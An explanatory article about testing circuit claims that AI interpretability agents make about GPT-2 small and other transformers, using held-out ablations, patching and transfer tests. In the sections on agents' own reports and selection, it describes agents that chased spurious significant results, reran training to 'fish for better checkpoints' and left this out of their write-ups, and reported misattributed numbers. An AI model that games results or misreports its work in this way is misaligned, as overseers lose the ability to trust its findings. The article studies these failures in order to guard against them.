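# Held-out causal interventions as acceptance tests for circuit claims proposed by AI agents

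## What is a circuit claim, and how does an agent arrive at one?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally, in terms that a person can check. Much of this research studies circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. For years, people found circuits by hand and described what each part did. Researchers have now begun to give some of this work to agents, which are language models that plan experiments, run them through software tools and interpret the results over many steps. The agent ends by making a claim about the network, which someone must then evaluate.

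### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so later layers can read what earlier layers wrote.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. When researchers say that a head "attends to" a token, they mean only that most of the weight falls on that token. An MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a block of simple artificial neurons) transforms the vector at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into one score,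 called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top guess for what comes next.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. The model is tiny by current standards, which is a large part of why people understand it so well.

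### What a circuit claim asserts

GPT-2 small completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

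"Interpretability in the Wild" claims that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small together carry out a simple procedure: find the names in the sentence, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the name that remains.

| Class of head | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
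| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copied information to signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
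| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | eight more heads | Take over the copying if someone disables the name movers |

A circuit claim states which components form the circuit and what each one does. Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They left the MLP layers intact throughout, so their claim does not cover those layers. Saying what a component does is a much stronger claim than saying it belongs to the circuit. Head 9.9 could matter to the output for many reasons, and "it copies the name it attends to" specifies one of them.

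The remaining part is the scope, the range of inputs over which the claim holds. For IOI the scope is narrow, covering only sentences from those templates, with two names, where the giver's name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that relies on spotting a repeated name should struggle if both names repeat. To test this, they put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces the two names and the one in which John gives something away. The model then wrongly ranked John above Mary 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so added length alone was not the cause. On the harder passages the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not explain. The 26-head account may be right for the templates but describe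 the model poorly on these passages. Without a stated scope, nobody can tell whether such a result counts against the claim.

### Intervening on the model

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not whether the output depends on what the head read. To find that out, researchers intervene by changing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) while the model is running, and record the effect on the logits.

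Ablation takes away a component's contribution. Consider head 9.9 at the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence.

- Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. The method is crude, because later components may rely on the head's usual average output, and a zero can then do damage that has nothing to do with losing the name "Mary".
- Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in them. Such an average keeps what is constant (a name belongs in this position) and loses what varies (which name). Had they averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the fact that one name occurs twice would have survived, since it is true of all of them.
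- Resample ablation uses the head's output on some other actual prompt, say "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The head then holds a value that it does produce on real text.

Activation patching also copies activations from one prompt to another, but with a pair of prompts that differ in one chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the experimenter saves the activations. The corrupted run uses a sentence with a different right answer; for IOI they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and makes "John" correct. The patched run repeats the corrupted sentence with one component's activation copied in from the clean run. If the output swings back towards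 "Mary", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The usual score is the normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference, Mary minus John, in that run. Suppose, for illustration, that the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0. The recovery is 3.5 / 7, or 0.5, so patching this component restores half of the effect. A score of 0 means the patch left the corrupted logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean one.

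An experimenter can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call copying from clean to corrupted denoising. They stress that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If component C needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not repair it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone repairs the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not break it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

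The choice of prompts also limits the result. Patching between the two sentences above finds components that register who gave the drink. A component that registers only that a person's name should come next has nearly the same activation in both, so the experiment will miss it. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a patching result holds for the prompts that produced it and can't be assumed to hold for others, which is why a circuit claim needs a scope.

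Steering needs no second prompt at the time of the test. The experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, d is a direction, and the number α sets how far to move h along d and which way. For the IOI sentence, d could be the average vector at the final "to" in sentences whose answer is "Mary" minus the average in sentences whose answer is "John". If d carries the answer, a positive α should raise "Mary" relative to "John" and a negative α should lower it.

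Some circuits consist of directions. In *circuit-tracer*, a software library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), circuits connect features, which are directions that an auxiliary network has learned to separate out from a model's activations. A user reads the texts on which a feature is most active, writes a label for it, then sets the feature to a new value and checks whether the output changes as the label suggests.

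All these interventions can target one component. To test a whole circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. This is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

The measure m is again the logit difference, taken with only the circuit C intact, with every component ablated ("empty"), and for the full model. The ratio is 0 when the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used a plain difference instead. Their circuit fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the performance. The ratio would also be 87% if the fully ablated model had a logit difference of zero between the names.

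A faithfulness score depends on only one part of a circuit claim, the list of components. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" in the table above would not change the score.

### Finding components and naming their roles

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. They looked for heads with a large direct effect on the output, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They mostly used a finer form of patching that changes one component's effect on a chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. This was slow, and algorithms now do much of the work.

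*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduces ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Working back from the output towards the input, ACDC replaces the activation along one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold set by the user, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit. Because one run per edge takes a lot of compute in a large model, edge attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all the edges at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. These estimates are less accurate but take much less compute.

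Both algorithms return a diagram with no explanation. A diagram of IOI would show that 9.9 affects the output and that 7.3 affects 9.9, but a person would still have to work out that 9.9 copies names and 7.3 suppresses the repeated one. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues found that on average 0.59 of the attention weight fell on the indirect object. They then tested what the heads write by simulating perfect attention to a single name and checking whether that name came out among the top five tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Experiments like these take judgement about what to try next, and people continued to do them by hand. Two systems from 2026 use agents instead.

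### HYVE

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* whether an agent can explain a circuit that somebody has already located. Their system, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives a list of the circuit's components and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs. They ran it mainly on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to contain a known algorithm, so every component has a correct explanation.

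HYVE takes one component at a time.

1. Observe. The agent writes a plan for what to look at, writes Python code to carry it out, runs the code and summarises the result. Interventions are off limits at this stage.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes a role for the component. The instructions ask for a falsifiable statement of what the component computes, at which positions, and what it passes on.
3. Validate. It designs an experiment with at least one causal intervention, states what result to expect if the hypothesis is right, runs the code and returns one of two verdicts, support or refute. The instructions tell it to choose "refute" when the result is ambiguous.

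After a refutation, the agent returns to the second step with the failed hypothesis added to its context. It gets at most three rounds per component. If no round ends in support, HYVE keeps the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component.

One of the test models outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input c, x, a it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its circuit has two components, an MLP layer and an attention head. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, HYVE first recorded the MLP layer's output for different letters. The outputs for x were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another. The agent hypothesised that the layer detects whether the current token is x. To test this, it replaced the layer's output for an x with its output for a c, then did the reverse, and found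 normalised effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, leading to a verdict of support.

After going through all the components, HYVE tags each one as an indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner and writes a sentence on its role in this particular task. It also describes the circuit as a whole, stating what the model does. HYVE correctly tagged the MLP layer as an indicator. Khan and colleagues withhold the five tags until the agent has gone through every component, so that it does not fit its hypotheses to them.

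### The agent of Haklay and colleagues

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, work with naturally trained models and with circuits that people had already published, IOI among them. Their agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It too starts from a given list of components, together with 20 sample prompts and some measurements made in advance on 10 of them. It has four tools:

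- attention patterns, which show how a head distributes its weight over the tokens
- the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into scores over the vocabulary, as though the model stopped there
- activation patching
- a utility that lists the token positions in a prompt

In each iteration the agent analyses the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and chooses the next experiments, stating the purpose of each. It can write its own prompts. The instructions require patching because observation alone cannot establish a causal role. Unlike HYVE, the process has no fixed sequence of stages. The run ends when the agent declares a final hypothesis, on average after 4.5 iterations and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorts the components into clusters with a shared function, using only the components' written descriptions, and each cluster has a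 description in plain language.

Haklay and colleagues print one agent's run on head 9.9, the name mover. The agent first noticed that the head attends to the person who is not giving anything. In a sentence where Gregory was the giver, 0.81 of the attention weight fell on "Joseph". The agent listed five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, the other person in any kind of action, or the name that comes first. It then wrote sentences with other verbs ("Robert and Lisa entered the room. Robert looked at"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. In its final hypothesis, the agent wrote that the head identifies human recipients after an action verb and "to", that it does not respond to companies and other non-human entities, and that ablating it lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent added that this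 specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

Most of this agrees with the published account, except for one sentence. The agent claims that the head encodes structural information and not the identity of a name, because patching did not carry specific names across. Wang and colleagues found that the head copies the name it attends to, so a patch from a sentence whose answer is "Ryan" should raise the logit of "Ryan". The disagreement may arise only because the patching tool reported changes in probability, which barely changes when the logit rises for a name that the model ranks far down. Either way, the two accounts predict different changes in that logit, which anybody could measure.

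### The proposal

Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory patching, which generates hypotheses about a circuit, from confirmatory patching, which tests an existing hypothesis. The two agents do both kinds of patching, but each agent proposes the role, picks the prompts, designs the test and interprets the result itself. Its discovery set consists of all the prompts and interventions it used along the way.

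The proposal adds a test that the agent does not control. The agent first writes down its claim, specifying which components are involved, what each does, on which inputs, and what should happen under particular interventions. It cannot change the claim afterward. Somebody else then runs held-out interventions, which are ablations, patches or steering experiments whose results the agent could not have used in forming the claim. For head 9.9, these might include patches between sentences with new names, scored by logit, and ablations in sentences about two companies, where the agent's account predicts almost no effect. The rule is to accept the claim only if these interventions turn out as it predicts.

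## Why is the evidence an agent gathers along the way not enough?

Both agents have to intervene on the network before they conclude anything, so their claims come with some causal evidence. Further interventions take compute and time, and are worth running only if the existing evidence is unreliable in ways that new evidence would fix.

### Selection

Suppose an agent has a wrong hypothesis about an attention head, and suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing the agent's own check by luck, perhaps because the agent happened to pick ten favourable prompts. If the agent tried only this hypothesis, a pass would be fairly good evidence. But an agent that tries 20 wrong hypotheses finds at least one that passes with probability

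1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The agent then stops and reports the hypothesis that passed, so the reader sees only one hypothesis and one successful check. HYVE's limit of three hypotheses per component lowers the probability to 14% for each component. A circuit of ten components still allows up to 30 wrong hypotheses, with a 79% chance that at least one passes.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If the agent reuses the same ten prompts for all of them, the hypotheses tend to pass or fail together and the probability is lower. On the other hand, the agent makes many more choices than there are hypotheses. It picks the prompts, the token position and the measure of success, and HYVE may run code up to five times at each stage. The 5% is only an illustration, because HYVE's verdict of "support" is the model's own reading of its results, and nobody knows how often that reading is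 wrong.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured selection by agents in ordinary data analysis. They simulated an employment programme with 2,000 participants, randomly assigned half of them to it, and recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant effect (one that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no effect) in 54% of the datasets for Claude Opus 5.5 and up to 98% for GPT-6-Luna. Testing nine outcomes at two times would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time if the 18 tests were independent, so Luna presumably also searched through subgroups and statistical models.

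The agents' analyses were valid in themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same programs, unchanged, on new datasets with no effect, the programs found a significant effect only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a valid 5% test should. The problem was that the agents had chosen each analysis based on its result on one dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning Luna on random subsets of the data. Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the subsets where that analysis gave at least as strong a result as before, and in 0.3% of the others. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

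Many effects in circuit experiments are too large to be luck. Searching through noise would not produce the nearly complete effects that HYVE found when it patched the MLP layer that detects the letter x. Selection is a bigger danger for the finer parts of a claim. For example, the agent may have to rely on a few prompts it wrote itself to decide whether head 9.9 in GPT-2 small responds to the recipient of a gift or to anyone other than the person acting.

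The data that suggested a hypothesis cannot test it independently. The agent that studied head 9.9 looked at sentences like the one about Gregory and Joseph and got the idea that the head finds the recipient. Those sentences would support the idea whether or not it holds anywhere else. The new sentences that the agent went on to write were real tests when it ran them, because the hypothesis could have failed. But the agent then revised its hypothesis to fit the results. The final version agrees with all the earlier sentences partly for that reason, so they are now part of the discovery set.

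This problem gets worse as the agent has more hypotheses to choose from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran a great many tests without correcting for their number, and it found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper lists similar results for neural networks, including plausible explanations, some of them circuits, that researchers obtained from networks with random weights. It argues that when the data do not single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits increases with the number of possible hypotheses. That number is enormous for an agent that may propose any role it can describe in English.

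### Experiments that do not test the hypothesis

Even an agent that tried only one hypothesis could support it with an experiment that would have given the same result if the hypothesis were false. Khan and colleagues give the best evidence on how often this happens, because they know the right answer for each of the 163 components in their 84 small circuits. They ran HYVE with four models. Two language models graded the written descriptions, and the lower grade counted. People rated the plans for the validation experiments on a sample of 17 components.

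| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| The same, with validation removed | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
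| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role-tag scores look better than they are, because most tags can be guessed from the component type. Of the 120 MLP layers in the benchmark, 72 are mappers, which transform the value at each position, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators, which summarise values across positions. Someone who labelled every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would score 104 out of 163, or 0.64, without running an experiment. Qwen's 0.67 is barely above that. The written descriptions are a harder test, on which the best model scored 0.59.

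In the human-rated sample, 94% of the three stronger models' hypotheses followed fully from what the models had observed. The models had more trouble designing experiments that could refute their hypotheses. The soundness scores are rough because the two raters agreed only moderately about which plans were sound, but individual cases show the problem clearly.

In the model that outputs the running fraction of x's, attention head L1H2 (head 2 of layer 1) receives a signal from the MLP layer that is 1 at each x and 0 elsewhere, and averages it over all the positions so far. For the input c, x, a, it averages 0, 1 and 0 and gets 1/3. The agent's account was mostly right, but it wrongly added that the head attends preferentially to the x's. If the head put all of its weight on the x, its average would be 1. To validate the account, the agent planned to mean-ablate the head on sequences with different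 fractions and see whether the output got worse. It would get worse whether the head attended evenly or preferentially to the x's, because the model needs the head in both cases. Inspecting the attention weights would have distinguished the two accounts.

Another agent studied a model that flags spam words. It hypothesised that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, which an MLP layer cannot do by itself because it processes each position separately. The agent planned to patch the layer at the positions of spam words, ablate one neuron, and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the layer matters, which the agent already knew because the layer was on its list of circuit components, but not whether the layer uses information from earlier tokens.

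A well-planned experiment also needs working code. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only about half of its code executions succeeded, mostly because of programming mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker experiments. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but the ablation of L1H2 would be no more informative if it ran without errors.

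Without HYVE's fixed stages, an agent may skip causal experiments. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reviewed what it did. It carried out a causal intervention in 15 cases and relied on observation alone in 12. In the remaining 4, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs and never loaded the model. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as HYVE did, 76.7% of the time. Someone who sees c, x, a turn into 0, 1/2, 1/3 can guess "running fraction of x's" without examining the network. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that the agent found out how the model performs the task.

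Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a naturally trained model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, as it adds three numbers ("A+B+C="). They gave HYVE a list of ten components, including four that the model barely needs even though they carry signals related to the answer. Three people rated the role descriptions against reference answers that Khan and colleagues had worked out by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, mainly because it mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. In the small models, Gemini had written the best task descriptions of the four LLMs.

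The last MLP layer, L31, shows how misleading such a signal can be. The logit lens, applied to the layer's output, places the correct sum among the top five tokens on 57% of the prompts, which makes it look as if this layer writes the answer. But the layer scores each of the three numbers, and the sum of any two of them, nearly as high. When Khan and colleagues replaced its output with zeros, the model's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%.

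### Agreement with published circuits

If the agent's own experiments are unreliable, its explanations can instead be checked against circuits that people have already worked out. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published analyses, including IOI in GPT-2 small and in another small model, Pythia-160M. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions. The agent did fairly well, but after looking into why, Haklay and colleagues concluded that the score had little value.

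One reason is that the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could already recall at least one circuit. When asked about the IOI circuit, with no experiments to go on, it listed heads by layer and number with their roles, and correctly named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because its analysis never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and its answers were imperfect. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible algorithm from the prompts alone, and because so few circuits have been published, a plausible guess is often close to the right one.

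The published labels are also not fully reliable. Earlier work described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This does not quite refute the original label, which concerned IOI sentences rather than general text. But a judge that scores the agent against the label would mark it down for noticing the inconsistency.

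Agreement also does not show whether the agent's experiments contributed anything. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The two did about equally well. Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to design experiments and revise its hypotheses as a real advantage that their scoring cannot detect. The extra experiments may also not have made the explanations any more accurate, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

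To find out whether Claude was reading the evidence or remembering the paper, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They randomly shuffled the results from each tool and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the true results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. Both systems ran on IOI three times at each of seven values of α. Accuracy hardly changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude had been reciting the paper, the noise should have made little difference at any level, so the fall shows that the experimental results mattered.

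The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret because Claude could have produced it either by filling the gaps from memory or by finding the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name and the shuffle moves that 0.8 to some other token. At α = 0.5 the two tokens get about 0.4 each. They look alike in any one sentence, but over ten sentences the right name keeps its 0.4 while the other 0.4 lands on a different token each time, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

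Khan and colleagues avoided much of this with their purpose-built models, and left the two IOI tasks out of their benchmark. That works for measuring an agent's general ability, but it does not help anyone judge a particular new claim, because a circuit that nobody has explained has no published answer to compare with.

### Agents' own reports

People usually rely on an agent's report to learn how it arrived at its claim, but such reports have been poor guides in the related field of machine-learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human-designed method, and Fable's achieved no real improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical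 training runs so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable described these reruns in its own working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. An agent could similarly repeat an ablation of a circuit on different samples of prompts until the effect looked large enough.

Errors are common even when agents don't invent results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied 135 papers that nine agents had written on open research problems. Only 21 had passed an integrity check by a language-model judge. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the number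 would accept 87% to 95% of these errors. The overall pass rate depends on the judge, since a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30, but the finding about misplaced numbers rests on human labels. The equivalent in a circuit claim would be to report the ablation effect of head 9.6 as that of head 9.9. The number would be real and look reasonable, but a fresh ablation of 9.9 would expose the mistake.

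Expert review of the finished report does not reliably catch selection either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data on the same question and often came to opposite conclusions. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of the human experts passed 78%. Each analysis was defensible by itself, and a reader of one report cannot see the others the agent might have written.

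Not all agents behave this way. The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) included a review of all the code and every call to the underlying model, which found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The reviewers were surprised that the agents dropped their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results, though some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early is a similar fault. This is good evidence that agents can report honestly, but it took a full audit to establish it for two projects. Honesty is also not sufficient. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes five agents that received a partly false assumption about electrons and muons along with their data. All five rejected the false part, but one then defended its choice of measurement by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when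 its own data gave 6.73.

### What the agent's own interventions are worth

The agent's own interventions are still useful. When Khan and colleagues removed HYVE's validation stage and passed the first hypothesis straight to the final explanation, the share of correctly described tasks fell for all four models, by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The two models that gained least from validation also had the most code failures, as expected if the gain comes from experiments that ran. Removing the observation stage lowered Claude's share by 18 points, so observation matters at least as much in some cases.

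In the Llama circuit, Claude corrected one of its own hypotheses by experiment. Head L16H1 attends mostly to the third number, C, and Claude first proposed that the head is a main route by which C reaches the end of the prompt. But ablating the head did not reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that L16H1 is a backup that matters only when two stronger heads, L15H3 and L15H31, are disabled. Ablating all three heads reduced accuracy more than ablating only the two stronger ones. Khan and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by hand. An agent that had looked only at attention patterns would have kept the first hypothesis, which was wrong.

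Validation improves explanations on average, but that doesn't establish which individual claims are correct. Claude with validation still misdescribed a quarter of the tasks, and Khan and colleagues could identify which ones only because they had the answers. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim about a new circuit has the agent's verdict of "support", which would be the same after a sound experiment as after the planned ablation of L1H2. The agent also tested its claim only on inputs that it chose or received, so its results don't show how far the claim holds beyond them.

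Even the evidence for L16H1 is incomplete. The first ablation, which had no effect, cannot count as evidence for the backup hypothesis, because Claude came up with that hypothesis to explain it. The triple ablation was a real test, but it shows only that the model needs the head once the other two are gone. Accuracy would also drop if the head supplied something else that addition requires. Showing that the head carries C requires changing C and nothing else. Khan and colleagues did this while preparing their reference answers. With the two stronger heads disabled, they gave L16H1 the activation it has on a prompt with a different third number, and the logit of the corresponding wrong sum rose by 0.875. The agent had no access to this result, which matches what its claim predicts.

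## What must be kept from the agent for a test to count as held out?

The agent that studied head 9.9 formed its claim from 20 sample prompts, the sentences it wrote itself and the patches it ran on them. Independent evidence has to come from data the agent hasn't used, which is scarce in most fields. A hospital has a limited number of patients, and once researchers have searched their records for a pattern, the same records can't confirm it. New evidence about a neural network is easier to get, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on any text and change any activation. GPT-2 small is small enough that a thousand new results take minutes.

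The tester therefore has to choose which inputs and interventions to use, since there are too many to test them all and a claim may pass on one selection and fail on another. The tester also has to make sure that the agent could not have fitted its claim to the selection.

### Fresh prompts from the same template

The easiest test draws new sentences from the templates used to generate the discovery set. Suppose an IOI generator has 15 templates, 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects. It can produce about 59 million sentences (15 × 100 × 99 × 20 × 20). If the agent has run 10,000 of them, a new random sample of 1,000 will contain on average 0.17 sentences the agent has seen. Such a sample protects against luck in the agent's choice of prompts.

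Holding out sentences but reusing their template protects against little beyond overfitting to the particular sentences the agent saw. Suppose an agent claims that head 9.9 responds to people who receive something. If every sentence in the template has a recipient, the results on 1,000 new sentences will fit the claim even if the head responds to anyone who isn't performing the action. Holding out words as well makes the test somewhat harder. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues built an indirect object identification (IOI) test set whose names and objects do not occur in the public training or test data. A circuit that worked only for familiar names would do badly on it, but the sentences still have the familiar form.

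Circuits usually pass tests on new prompts of the kind used to find them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found each circuit automatically from 600 prompts and scored it on 200 others of the same kind. They used EAP-IG, a more accurate form of edge attribution patching, and kept 5% of the model's edges. The median faithfulness was 0.90, and no circuit scored below 0.3.

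### Variants of the task

Rai and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the task stays the same and the prompts change. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and their boxes, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and ends with a question about what one box contains. The variants differ in complexity, wording or domain. One IOI variant adds a third person, and another replaces the names with letters, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store".

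They compared variants in pairs, changing one feature at a time. For variants A and B, they found one circuit on A and another on B, and ran both on B's test prompts. The measure of transfer from A to B is the shortfall:

shortfall = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

Some shortfall will appear by chance because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues resampled a variant's test prompts twice, computed the same circuit's faithfulness on both samples, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. The median noise floor was 0.056. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

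They ran the test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model couldn't do well.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total depends heavily on entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs, and many of those pairs share a variant. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. Failure to transfer is common, but the overall 32% of pairs that transfer both ways is not an estimate for circuits in general.

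The clearest failures came from replacing names with letters in IOI. In all three models, circuits found on either version failed to transfer to the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. The model answered 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly, so difficulty with the task doesn't explain the drop. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the result on the three-person version, where the model's accuracy was only 60.8%.

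Some failures are smaller. In Llama, the circuit for three-person IOI had a faithfulness of 0.91 on prompts with an extra sentence. This counts as a failure because the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.98, but a tester who required at least 0.8 would have accepted the first circuit. Because the result depends on the standard, the tester should choose the standard before seeing the scores.

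An entity-binding circuit in Qwen shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Rai and colleagues listed eight objects in eight boxes and varied only which box the prompt asked about. The table compares the circuit found on questions about the first box with the circuit found on each box's own questions:

| Box in the question | Faithfulness of the first-box circuit | Faithfulness of that box's own circuit |
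|---|---|---|
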